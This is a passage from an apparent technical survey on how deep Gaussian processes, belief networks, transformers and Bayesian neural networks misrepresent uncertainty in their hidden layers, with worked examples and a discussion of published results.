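A deep Gaussian process gives a distribution over the function at each layer, so one can check whether a 90% band for $f_1(x)$ contains the true $f_1(x)$ about 90% of the time. This requires knowing the true $f_1$, so the experimenter picks a function for each layer, generates data by passing inputs through them, fits the model to the inputs and outputs alone, and compares the bands with the chosen functions.

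If the experimenter draws those functions from the model's own prior, this is SBC applied to function values. If the functions are fixed in advance, even exact inference can have poor coverage. With the standard normal prior and noise from the previous example, if the true mean is always 3, the exact posterior's 90% interval contains it only about 25% of the time, because the prior pulls every estimate toward zero. If the true mean is instead drawn from the prior each time, the interval contains it exactly 90% of the time. So when a layer's bands have poor coverage on synthetic data, the cause may be a bad approximation or a prior that does not suit the chosen functions. Comparing the bands with a reference posterior can distinguish these causes.

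### Relabelled and rescaled units

If we swap two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the old unit 1 is now unit 2. Deep Gaussian processes allow similar changes. If $y=f_2(f_1(x))$, we can double $f_1$ and stretch $f_2$ to compensate, or flip the sign of $f_1$ and mirror $f_2$, without changing any output.

Ambiguity in the order, sign and scale of hidden units does no harm within a single trained network with fixed weights. Each unit keeps its label, and one can compare its probability with the exact posterior by enumeration. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the weights or functions are uncertain, or when someone wants to know whether a hidden value is true. Real data contain inputs and outputs but not $f_1(x)$, so they cannot distinguish between labellings that predict the same outputs. For example,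 a band from 1 to 2 for a hidden value and a band from 2 to 4 may describe the same model on two scales. A prior can fix the scale by convention, but it usually doesn't fix the order of the units or their signs.

Simulations do not fully solve this problem. If the prior treats $f_1$ and $-f_1$ alike, the exact posterior gives half its probability to each version. Many approximate methods find only one, so in about half of the simulations the true function is the mirror image of the one they found. The ranks then cluster at both ends, the usual sign of overconfidence. The approximation is overconfident about $f_1$, because it misses half of the posterior, but the missing half makes no difference to any prediction.

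This difficulty mostly does not affect readouts, because they are judged by outcomes. Probes and the tuned lens learn whatever labelling the layer uses, but the plain logit lens cannot adapt to it. For latent variables and functions, tests are safer when they use quantities that relabelling does not change, such as the likelihood of the data, the number of hidden units that are on, or the correlation between a layer's values at two inputs.

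## How passing averages through a network distorts probabilities

Many networks have hidden units whose activations are numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number can be read as a probability, for instance that a photograph contains a wheel. In a sigmoid network, where every unit applies the function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the previous layer, we can make this reading precise by treating each hidden unit as a binary random variable that is on with the probability $\sigma$ returns. The network then becomes a sigmoid belief network, in which each hidden unit has an exact probability of being on, and we can check whether the unit's activation in the original network equals that probability.

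Usually they don't. The ordinary layer-by-layer computation, called the forward pass, only approximates inference in the belief network, as Shekhovtosv, Flach and Busta (2018) explain in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*. Let $H$ be the on-off pattern of one layer. Given an input $x$, a unit in the next layer is on with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot H+b)\mid x\big]=\sum_{h}P(H=h\mid x)\,\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

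The forward pass instead computes $\sigma(w\cdot\mathbb{E}[H\mid x]+b)$. It applies the sigmoid once, to the average pattern, whereas exact inference applies it to every pattern and then averages the results.

### Where the error enters

Given only the input, each activation in the first hidden layer is an exact probability, because the layer's units depend on known numbers and there is nothing to average over.

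Errors can start in the second layer. Suppose a first-layer unit $h$ is on with probability 0.3, and a second-layer unit $A$ copies it by being on with probability $\sigma(20h-10)$. This probability is 0.99995 when $h$ is on and 0.00005 when it is off, so $A$ is on about 30% of the time. The forward pass uses 0.3 as the value of $h$ and computes the probability that $A$ is on as $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018.

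Now suppose $h$ is on with probability 0.5, two second-layer units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is on with probability $\sigma(10A+10B-15)$. The output is on 99.3% of the time if both copies are on, 0.7% of the time if only one is, and almost never if neither is.

| Calculation | What it assumes about $A$ and $B$ | Probability that the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Both on half the time, both off half the time | 0.497 |
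| Independent copies of $h$ | All four patterns equally likely | 0.252 |
| Forward pass | Both fixed at 0.5 | 0.007 |

The forward pass computes the right probability for all three hidden units, since $\sigma(20\times0.5-10)=0.5$. Its output is nevertheless too low by a factor of about 70, so checking the hidden units one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Given only the input, the exact probability that $h$ is on is 0.5. If we also observe that the output is on, the exact posterior probability rises to nearly 1. The forward pass does not use the observed output, so it leaves the probability at 0.5.

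The value 0.007 is the wrong probability for the belief network, but the event may actually happen in 0.7% of such cases. If so, the forward pass is calibrated and exact inference is badly off. Ordinary training fits the forward pass's output to the labels and doesn't directly push the hidden activations to equal the belief network's probabilities.

### How large the error is

Write $z$ for the weighted sum that enters a unit, with mean $m$. A second-order expansion gives

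$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The forward pass keeps only $\sigma(m)$. Because $\sigma''$ is positive for negative $m$ and negative for positive $m$, the forward pass tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The error is small when $\sigma$ is nearly straight around $m$ or when the variance is small, as happens with small weights or nearly certain units.

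The same condition holds beyond sigmoid networks. Shen and Cremers (2020), in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, extend the probabilistic interpretation to softmax layers, residual networks and approximate versions of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. They describe the forward pass as a coarse approximation that is accurate only when the weights are small or the function is already linear. They suggest that this might help explain why weight decay works, which is plausible, but other explanations of weight decay don't need the probabilistic interpretation.

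Shekhovtsov and colleagues give an example with no shared parent. A unit is meant to detect a car by requiring both a wheel and a roof. Its weights make it 95% likely to be on when both parts are present and 5% likely when only one is. If each part is independently present with probability 0.5, both are present 25% of the time, and exact inference gives a probability of 0.26 that the unit is on. The forward pass gives 0.05, the same as when one part is certainly present and the other certainly absent. They see this as a conceptual flaw in the common view of a sigmoid network as a hierarchy of part detectors.

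They also measured the error inside larger networks. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random binary units, they estimated each unit's true mean from 1,000 samples and compared it with the value from the forward pass. The average error, as a fraction of the units' average standard deviation, was 0.02 in the first hidden layer, 0.10 in the third and 0.33 in the eighth. Sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 0.025, so the first-layer figure is consistent with no error in the forward pass. This is fairly direct evidence that the distortion grows with depth, although the comparison is with the belief network's own means, not with observed outcomes.

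### An infinite tree that makes the forward pass exact

The forward pass is inexact for the original belief network, but Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, construct another probabilistic model for which it is exact. They do this in two steps, which correspond to the two drops in the table.

The first step turns the network into a tree by removing shared parents. Whenever a unit feeds several others, each of them gets its own copy of that unit and of everything that feeds into it. In the example, $A$ and $B$ each get their own copy of $h$. Both copies are still on with probability 0.5, but they can now take different values, so $A$ and $B$ become independent and the output falls from 0.497 to 0.252.

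The second step introduces averaging by replacing every unit except the output with $L$ copies, again with their own ancestors, and dividing the outgoing weights by $L$. The output then depends on the average of many independent copies of $A$ and $B$, which settles near 0.5 as $L$ grows. If we sample the tree from the input towards the output, the output is on with probability 0.252 for $L=1$, 0.041 for $L=10$ and 0.009 for $L=100$. The limit is 0.007, the probability given by the forward pass.

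Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this limit. Their theorem on probabilities concerns any hidden unit $H$ with observed parents $g_j$ and hidden parents that are on with probabilities $q_i$:

$$P(H=1\mid x)\;\to\;\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j g_j+\sum_i\theta_i q_i\Big)\quad\text{as } L\to\infty$$

The $w_j$ and $\theta_i$ are the weights from those parents. The right-hand side is the forward pass's activation, so every unit's probability in the tree matches its activation in the network. The proof works with an undirected form of the tree. Summing out the $L$ copies of one hidden parent multiplies the odds that $H$ is on by

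$$\big(1-q_i+q_i e^{\theta_i/L}\big)^L\;\to\;e^{\theta_i q_i}$$

which is exactly what a parent with the fixed value $q_i$ would contribute.

Their theorem on gradients concerns the tree's log-likelihood for the labels, with all hidden units summed out. In the limit, the derivative of this log-likelihood with respect to each weight equals that of the network's cross-entropy loss. Standard training is therefore correct for the infinite tree, but not in general for the original binary network.

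This gives the activations a consistent probabilistic meaning by changing the model, but 0.007 is still a poor approximation to 0.497. The tree's hidden units also behave differently from those in the original network. The proof relies on a child's influence on any single copy of its parent vanishing as $L$ grows. Observing that the output is on therefore leaves each copy of $h$ with a probability of 0.5 of being on, whereas in the original network it nearly determines the value of $h$.

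### Fine-tuning with sampled hidden units

An infinite tree cannot be run, so Li and colleagues develop a training method with a finite $L$. They keep the original network but draw a continuous value for each hidden unit from a Gaussian with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/L$, where $p$ is the unit's probability given the previous layer. As $L$ grows, the units become less noisy and the computation approaches the forward pass. The method uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample hidden values that fit both the input and the label, then adjusts the weights to make those values more likely.

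The method keeps shared parents shared, so it is quite different from the tree at small $L$. In the worked example with $L=10$, the tree gives 0.041, while the continuous model gives about 0.36 because $A$ and $B$ still depend on the same $h$.

For the main experiments, they generated data from small Bayesian (directed) and Markov (undirected) networks with known weights. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, with four binary inputs and one binary output. They trained a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of four units for 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned it for 20 more epochs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or Gibbs sampling, a slower method that keeps the units binary. Since they knew the true probability of the output, they could report the mean absolute error of the predicted probabilities, averaged over 100 runs.

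They also tested the method on two binary tasks from Covertype, a real dataset about forest cover. They reported ECE because the true probabilities for this dataset are unknown. The table gives some of the best and worst results.

| Data | Epochs before fine-tuning | Measure | Before | Gibbs | Hamiltonian, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, weight scale 0.3 | 1,000 | Absolute error | 0.0344 | 0.0367 | 0.0235 |
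| Directed, weight scale 10 | 1,000 | Absolute error | 0.0549 | 0.0797 | 0.0726 |
| Undirected, weight scale 3 | 100 | Absolute error | 0.0087 | 0.0236 | 0.0057 |
| Covertype, label 1 | 1,000 | ECE | 10.85% | 8.51% | 6.88% |
| Covertype, label 2 | 100 | ECE | 4.27% | 7.80% | 7.72% |

Across the 14 synthetic settings, fine-tuning with $L=10$ reduced the error in nine and increased it in five. The error fell in all eight settings where the weights that generated the data had a scale of 1 or less, but in only one of the six with larger weights. With $L=1000$, the results mostly stayed close to the original network's, as expected from the theory.

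This fits poorly with the idea that better inference means better calibration. The forward pass approximates the binary network worst when weights are large, so one might expect sampling to help most there. Gibbs sampling, the method most faithful to the binary network, beat the original network in only three of the 14 settings. Twenty epochs may be too few to adapt weights that earlier training had fitted to the forward pass. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a real disadvantage of the binary model.

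The Covertype results are weaker evidence. Fine-tuning with $L=10$ lowered ECE in three of four settings, but there were no significance tests, and each test set had only 200 examples, a sample size at which Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE is systematically too high. The method is also slow. On one of the synthetic datasets, 1,000 epochs of ordinary training took about a minute, while 20 epochs of fine-tuning took over ten minutes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and about 46 minutes with Gibbs sampling.

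All these scores evaluate the output, which is the larger gap for the question of calibration inside the network. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix scores the hidden units. With only eight hidden units, it would have been easy to compute the exact posteriors by enumeration and compare the activations with them.

### Passing on variances as well as means

Moment matching is a cheaper repair. It passes two numbers per unit to the next layer, a mean and a variance, and at each step replaces the true distribution by a simple one with the same mean and variance. Shekhovtosv and colleagues derive the rules for common layers. For a weighted sum of units with means $\mu_i$ and variances $s_i^2$, they are

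$$m=\sum_i w_i\mu_i+b,\qquad v\approx\sum_i w_i^2 s_i^2$$

and a sigmoid unit that receives this sum is on with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+3v/\pi^2}}\right)$$

If $v$ is zero, this reduces to the forward pass. Otherwise it divides the sum by a number above 1, as temperature scaling does, but the temperature depends on the input and on how uncertain the previous layer is. For a binary unit, the variance to pass on is its mean times one minus its mean.

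The formula for $v$ holds only if the units are uncorrelated. In the worked example, $A$ and $B$ each have a variance of 0.25, so the formula gives $v=50$ and the output probability is 0.22. This is far better than 0.007 and close to the 0.252 for independent copies. But $A$ and $B$ always agree, so the true variance is 100, and using it raises the output probability only to 0.29. The rest of the gap to 0.497 arises because the sum takes only the values $-15$ and 5, a distribution that a bell-shaped curve approximates poorly.

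In the CIFAR-10 network with random binary units, moment matching cut the error in the eighth hidden layer from 0.33 to 0.19 standard deviations. At the output, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampled class probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.46 to 0.21.

Moment matching did much worse when the only noise was in the input image. By the last layers of a similar CIFAR-10 network, the estimated standard deviation was 7% of the true one. Neighbouring units in a convolutional layer respond to overlapping parts of the image, and their errors were positively correlated on average, so ignoring the correlations lowered the estimated variance at layer after layer. The underestimate is smaller in networks with random binary units because each layer adds new noise, which outweighs the noise from earlier layers.

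The same method works for Bayesian neural networks, where the weights also have variances. The thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) uses it to replace repeated sampling from an approximate posterior over the weights with one pass. Accuracy on handwritten digits was about the same as with sampling, but the variances needed a global correction factor of 0.3 in one network and 0.4 in another. Factors below 1 suggest that the uncorrected variances were too large, and so that moment matching does not always produce overconfidence. Klein hypothesises that the mismatch arises mainly because the method neglects everything beyond the mean and variance.

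Klein also found that a Gaussian approximation can preserve total uncertainty while distorting how much of it is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. In an artificial case with high epistemic uncertainty, the approximation left the total entropy unchanged but lowered the mutual information from 0.109 to 0.061, an underestimate of about 44%. The difference appeared as aleatoric uncertainty.

To keep the correlations, one can track a probability for every on-off pattern of a layer. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021) does this for networks with binary activations. In the worked example, this method would account for $A$ and $B$ being both on or both off, and return 0.497. Working one layer at a time takes much less computation than summing over all the network's hidden units at once, but the computation still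 grows as $2^{2d}$ for layers of width $d$. Ten units per layer require about a million transitions between patterns, and fifty require about $10^{30}$. A sampled version avoids this exponential growth, and its computation grows with the square of the number of samples.

### Do transformers perform belief propagation?

Some recent work makes a much stronger claim, that the forward pass is already proper probabilistic inference. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, argues that every transformer with sigmoid activations carries out belief propagation, whatever its weights. In belief propagation, each variable in a graph repeatedly updates its probability using messages from its neighbours. For two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ about a yes-or-no variable, the update is

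$$\frac{m_0m_1}{m_0m_1+(1-m_0)(1-m_1)}=\sigma\big(\text{logit}(m_0)+\text{logit}(m_1)\big),\qquad \text{logit}(m)=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

In this account, attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) collects the messages, and the feed-forward part combines them. Each layer performs one round of a weighted version of the update.

A proof assistant has checked the proof, but how much the theorem establishes is still an open question. Coppola defines the theorem's graph from the transformer's own computation, with attention scores as edges and feed-forward weights as the rules for combining messages. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and replies that the content lies in identifying the two computations with each other. But a graph built to match the computation need not describe anything outside the transformer. The theorem doesn't establish that its variables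 correspond to facts or that its probabilities match observed frequencies, so it can't show that a trained transformer is calibrated, at the output or in its hidden layers.

Belief propagation can also give wrong probabilities on its own graph, because it treats incoming messages as independent, which is true on a tree but not on a graph with loops. Two messages of 0.8 combine to 0.94, but if both came from the same source, the correct probability would still be 0.8. The worked example has such a loop, since $h$ reaches the output through both $A$ and $B$. Belief propagation from the input gives 0.252 at the output instead of 0.497.

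Coppola's stronger results cover narrower cases. Specially constructed weights give exact posteriors on tree-structured graphs, and another theorem shows that a sigmoid transformer can be exact for all inputs only with weights of this kind. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. In one experiment, a small transformer trained on 18,000 random two-variable problems reproduced the exact posteriors on new problems with an average error of 0.00075, which shows that a transformer can learn to compute posteriors when trained on exact ones. That transformer used ReLU rather than sigmoid activations, and Coppola accepts that its internal values need not be the quantities in the proof. A separate test on 500 loopy graphs found average errors below 0.004, but it ran belief propagation directly, on graphs of at most six variables.

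### What a network can represent

A network's probabilities could also be wrong because no setting of its weights expresses the right distribution. *Deep Belief Networks Are Exact* (Smirnov, 2026) rules this out for sigmoid belief networks, showing that with finite weights they can exactly represent any distribution over $n$ binary variables that gives every pattern a positive probability. The probabilities must be positive because a sigmoid with finite inputs never reaches 0 or 1. Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 2008 that such networks can come arbitrarily close, and asked whether they can be exact.

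The construction begins with nearly all the probability on one pattern and moves a share of it to each of the others in turn. Each move takes three layers, which copy the current pattern, detect whether it is the starting one, and if so switch to the new pattern with a chosen probability. Finite weights make each move slightly unreliable. Smirnov uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that some choice of the shares exactly cancels these errors, but the proof does not identify it. For $n$ variables, the network has $3(2^n-1)+1$ layers of at most $n+1$ units each, which is 3,070 layers for ten variables.

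A forward pass can be inaccurate even when the network represents the distribution exactly. By Smirnov's theorem, there is a network whose units, when sampled, produce 00 and 11 almost half the time each and the other two patterns rarely. A forward pass through this network returns only two numbers, one per variable. We cannot tell from these numbers that the variables almost always agree, just as with the two independently drawn bits in the first section.

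The forward pass may get even those two numbers wrong. The construction uses large weights to copy patterns from layer to layer, the same kind of copying that turned 0.3 into 0.018 above. A network can therefore represent exactly the right distribution while its activations are poor estimates of its own probabilities.

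## How approximate posteriors lose uncertainty in intermediate layers

A forward pass does not use the observed output to revise its hidden probabilities. Revising them requires a posterior, which deep models usually approximate with variational inference. This method searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q$ closest to the exact posterior $p$. The most common choice is a factorised (mean-field) family, which treats parts of the model as independent. But the layers are often strongly dependent once we condition on the data, because what a later layer must compute to fit the data depends on what the earlier layers computed. A $q$ that ignores this dependence usually underestimates the uncertainty about each part.

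### Two correlated variables

Suppose the exact posterior over two unknown quantities is Gaussian, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We fit two independent Gaussians by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\theta)\big]$$

The divergence is smallest when the fitted means equal the exact means. If both fitted variances are $s^2$, the divergence is then $s^2/0.19-\ln s^2$ plus a constant, which is smallest at $s^2=0.19$. Each fitted variance is therefore 0.19 instead of 1, and a 90% interval built from $q$ contains the true value only 53% of the time.

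This happens because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages over $q$, so the penalty is large wherever $q$ puts probability and the exact posterior $p$ has almost none. The exact posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge, and a round $q$ with variances of 1 would put much of its probability off the ridge. The penalty for missing the ends of the ridge is much smaller. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, would give the correct variances of 1, as *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) derives, but it requires averages over the exact posterior, which we cannot compute.

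The value 0.19 is $1-0.9^2$, the variance that one quantity would have if we knew the other exactly. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, analyse the general Gaussian case, where each quantity's fitted variance is its variance given all the others, which equals one over the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. They prove that a fitted variance never exceeds the true variance, and that at least one is smaller whenever any of the quantities are correlated. With many variables, each pair having a correlation of 0.9, the fitted variances fall further, towards 0.10. In their non-Gaussian examples, the variances shrank on average, but not for every variable.

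An approximation that understates uncertainty about parameters can still overstate uncertainty about some predictions. In the example, $q$ gives a variance of 0.38 for both the sum and the difference of the two quantities. The exact variances are 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, so $q$ gives a tenth of the correct variance for the sum and almost twice the correct variance for the difference.

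*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyses factorised posteriors in Bayesian linear regression. The data precisely constrain the combinations of weights that determine predictions on inputs like the training data. If the prior has the same variance in every direction, the factorised posterior's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's. A factorised approximation can therefore be underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident in directions the data rarely cover. In an extreme high-dimensional case, its predictive variance on familiar inputs is no lower than the prior's. The theorems cover only linear models.

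The approximation can also distort other quantities the model learns alongside the posterior, such as the prior standard deviation. In a 12-feature linear regression in the thesis *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022), a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix recovered the true value of 0.155, while a factorised one gave 0.092. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes a general remedy that combines factorised fits to resampled versions of the data to recover the missing covariances and, after a simple adjustment, the correct variances. The guarantee applies to large datasets and a correctly specified model.

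### Layers that settle on one function

In a deep Gaussian process the unknowns are whole functions, one or more per layer. The standard method comes from Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*. It summarises the function at layer $\ell$ by its values $u_\ell$ at $M$ chosen inputs, called inducing points. If we know these values, the Gaussian process prior determines how the function behaves in between. The method then approximates the posterior over the values by

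$$q(u_1,\dots,u_L)=q(u_1)\cdots q(u_L),\qquad q(u_\ell)=\mathcal{N}(m_\ell,S_\ell)$$

and adjusts the means $m_\ell$ and covariances $S_\ell$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y\mid f_L)\big]-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(u_\ell)\,\|\,p(u_\ell)\big]$$

where $f_L$ stands for the last layer's values at the training inputs. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises departures from the prior. $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and for a fixed model, the higher the bound, the smaller the divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior. To estimate the first term, one draws a value from the first layer, uses it as the input to the second, and so on. The method is "doubly stochastic" because it uses random draws through the layers and random subsets of the data.

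Salimbeni and Deisenroth say their method does not force independence between layers, while *Inter-domain Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) lists independence across layers as one of its assumptions. The two descriptions concern different quantities. The hidden values depend on one another because each layer receives the previous layer's sampled output, but the functions that produce those values are independent under $q$.

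Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* that an approximate posterior in which the layers' functions are independent forces each layer to become almost deterministic. Their example has three layers, each of which is either $f(x)=x$ or $f(x)=-x$. When the data show that $y=x$, four of the eight combinations fit, those with zero or two sign flips. If all eight combinations are equally likely under the prior, the exact posterior gives each of these four a probability of 1/4, so each layer flips the sign with probability 1/2.

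An approximate posterior that treats the layers as independent can't reproduce this dependence. If each layer flipped the sign half the time, half of all samples would predict $y=-x$. Even a 1% chance of a flip in each layer would give the wrong sign in 2.9% of samples. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, this would lower the average log-likelihood of a single observation at $x=1$ by about 590. Making all three layers deterministic adds only 2.1 to the divergence terms, so the bound is highest when each layer either always flips the sign or never does.

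The same trade-off applies to smooth functions. Suppose a layer receives an input $\bar h+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the uncertainty left by earlier layers, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Let $\mu$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the layer's own function at each input. If the function is independent of $\varepsilon$, then for small $\tau$

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(\bar h+\varepsilon)\big]\approx s^2(\bar h)+\tau^2\Big[\mu'(\bar h)^2+\tfrac12\,(s^2)''(\bar h)\Big]$$

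(Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues omit the ½ in their main formula but include it in the worked case in their appendix. The argument does not depend on it.) The squared slope is never negative, so uncertainty at one layer normally adds to uncertainty at the next. If the observations have almost no noise, the output must have almost no variance at the training inputs, which is possible only if the variance is removed from the hidden layers.

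An exception occurs when $(s^2)''$ is negative enough to outweigh the slope. This can happen in a layer with one inducing point, whose value is zero, when the input is more than about 0.7 length scales away. Noise sometimes moves the input towards the inducing point, where the function is better known, and this can lower the average variance. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues regard the case as degenerate because it requires inputs that the inducing points cover poorly. As they add inducing points across the input region, the most negative value of $(s^2)''$ approaches zero.

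Consistent with this account, Popescu and colleagues (2020) found in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels* that, in models with a zero prior mean, hidden-layer variance collapses as the number of inducing points increases. Adding inducing points normally improves a sparse approximation, but here it can remove the uncertainty in the hidden layers.

When the data are noisy, independent layers can keep some variance. But this variance is observation noise divided among the layers, rather than uncertainty about which functions produced the data.

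### How much variance disappears

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues fitted a two-layer model to noiseless data between $-1$ and 1. They tried factorised layers and two alternatives with dependent layers. The table shows averages over ten runs for the factorised version and the alternative that kept the most variance.

| Approximation | Variance of $f_1(0)$ | Variance of $f_2(0)$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
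| Factorised layers | 0.000002 | 0.00011 | 13.4 |
| Linked inducing points | 0.0022 | 0.050 | 36.3 |

The linked version's variance was about 1,100 times larger in the first layer and 450 times larger in the second. Its bound was also 23 higher, well beyond the standard deviations across runs of 8.0 and 3.6. The higher bound is evidence that the wider posterior is the better approximation, but it does not show that 0.0022 is the right variance. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues had no exact reference because they found the available Hamiltonian Monte Carlo implementation too unstable.

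A model can predict outputs well even if a layer has collapsed. In the example with sign flips, a model that has collapsed to three unflipped layers predicts $y=x$ everywhere, as does the exact posterior, so the two score the same on every measure of output calibration. But their hidden layers differ. At $x=1$, the exact posterior gives first-layer values of 1 and $-1$ equal probability, while the collapsed model gives all the probability to 1.

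That loss is harmless relabelling, but other losses remove information a user may want. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also modelled a heartbeat recording as $f(g(t))$, where $g$ stretches and compresses time and $f$ is the underlying signal. Many smooth time warps explain the recording about equally well. The model with dependent layers returned a wide range of them, while the factorised one returned nearly a single warp. The factorised model's certainty would badly mislead anyone using it to find out how the rhythm varied, even if it fit the recording very well. Compositions that agree at the training inputs can also disagree elsewhere, so the collapse may reduce the output's uncertainty away from the data.

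### Restoring the dependence between layers

The most direct fix is to replace the separate Gaussians with one joint Gaussian over the inducing values of all layers. One can then no longer integrate out the inducing values layer by layer, so one has to sample them first and then sample the hidden values. This makes the estimates noisier, and drawing the samples takes time proportional to $L^3M^3$. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues reduce the computation by letting each layer depend directly only on the one before it, which allows an exact integral and makes the number of parameters grow linearly with depth.

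In their experiment, the joint Gaussian raised the first layer's variance only to 0.00004. A Gaussian can express only pairwise correlations, which are sometimes not enough. Across the four valid combinations of sign flips, the signs of any two layers are uncorrelated, and the only constraint involves all three layers together. A joint Gaussian can't represent that constraint, so it would still cover only one combination.

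Linking the inducing points avoids this difficulty. $q$ then describes the hidden values that a common set of inputs takes at each layer, rather than describing each function separately. The sampled values at one layer serve as the inducing inputs of the next. In the sign example, we can draw the first-layer and second-layer values for the input 1 independently, each as 1 or $-1$. The second function is whatever maps the first value to the second, and the third is whatever maps the second value to the observed output, so every combination fits the data. According to the paper, computation grows as $LNM^3$ for $N$ training inputs, compared with $LNM^2$ for passing the data through the layers when the inducing values are already known.

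Ober and Aitchison (2021), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors*, extend this idea to Bayesian neural networks, which they treat as special cases of deep Gaussian processes. They start from the best possible posterior for the last layer's weights when the earlier weights are fixed. For regression, this posterior has an exact formula because the last layer is a Bayesian linear regression from its input features to the targets.

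Suppose a network has two weights and output $w_2w_1x$, and the data establish that $w_1w_2$ is close to 1. The regression then gives a $w_2$ near 0.5 when the sampled $w_1$ is 2, and near 2 when the sampled $w_1$ is 0.5. A factorised posterior would instead have to keep both weights close to one fixed pair of values.

To apply the same principle at every layer, Ober and Aitchison learn a set of "global" inducing inputs at the network's input and pass them through the sampled weights. Each layer has learned pseudo-outputs, and its weights come from regressing these on the incoming features. The regression has to be recomputed for every sample of the earlier weights. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 86.7% accuracy without data augmentation, close to the 88% of a sampling method that used augmentation. This shows that the approach works beyond toy problems, but output accuracy is weak evidence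 that the uncertainty in the hidden layers is right.

### Collapse to the prior in deep Gaussian processes

Hidden layers can also end up with too much uncertainty. Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*, study posterior collapse, in which $q$ becomes equal to the prior and the model explains the data as noise. Posterior collapse also ruins the output, unlike the loss of variance described above.

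They trace the problem to initialization. Implementations commonly set the initial means $m_\ell$ to zero. If the prior mean is also zero, every hidden layer's average output is zero for any input, so the last layer receives a poor signal. Training can then settle in a bad local optimum, where the noise parameter accounts for the variation in the targets.

Many practitioners use a linear prior mean for the hidden layers, which initially passes the input through almost unchanged. The usual justification was that without it, very deep compositions map different inputs to the same value. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues argue that the linear mean instead helps by giving training a better start. They kept the zero prior mean and chose the initial $m_\ell$ so that each hidden layer began close to the identity function. On synthetic data and eight real datasets, this prevented the collapse, and predictions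 were about as good as with the linear mean, sometimes better.

Popescu and colleagues found that a linear mean also prevents the variance collapse that occurs in zero-mean models. But when the layer compresses high-dimensional data, it leaves little variance in the directions that the compression discards.

### Bayesian neural networks

For Bayesian neural networks, the best-known results concern uncertainty between clusters of data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian for every weight. Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

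$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(a)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(b)]$$

The same bound holds on lines that perpendicularly cross a plane where one input coordinate is zero. So if the data form clusters at $-1$ and 1, and the network's standard deviation is 0.1 at both, it can be at most 0.14 at the origin, however little the data constrain the function there. Changing the optimiser or prior cannot remove this limit, because the theorem covers every member of the factorised family.

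They prove a stricter limit for Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units at prediction time and treats the resulting networks as posterior samples. If the inputs are never dropped, the variance is a convex function of the input, so on the line between two points it can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. In the example, this limits the standard deviation between the points to 0.1.

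The proof shows where independence matters. With the first layer's weights fixed, the output variance is

$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi_i(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $w_i$ are the output weights, $b$ is the bias and $\psi_i(x)$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$. Each squared ReLU activation is convex in $x$, and so is a sum of them with positive coefficients. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which would let the variance rise in the middle and fall at the ends.

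Exact inference doesn't seem to have this limitation. Foong and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a 50-unit network with exact inference in its infinitely wide counterpart. The two agreed closely, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters of data than at them. The factorised and dropout approximations were about as confident between the clusters as at them.

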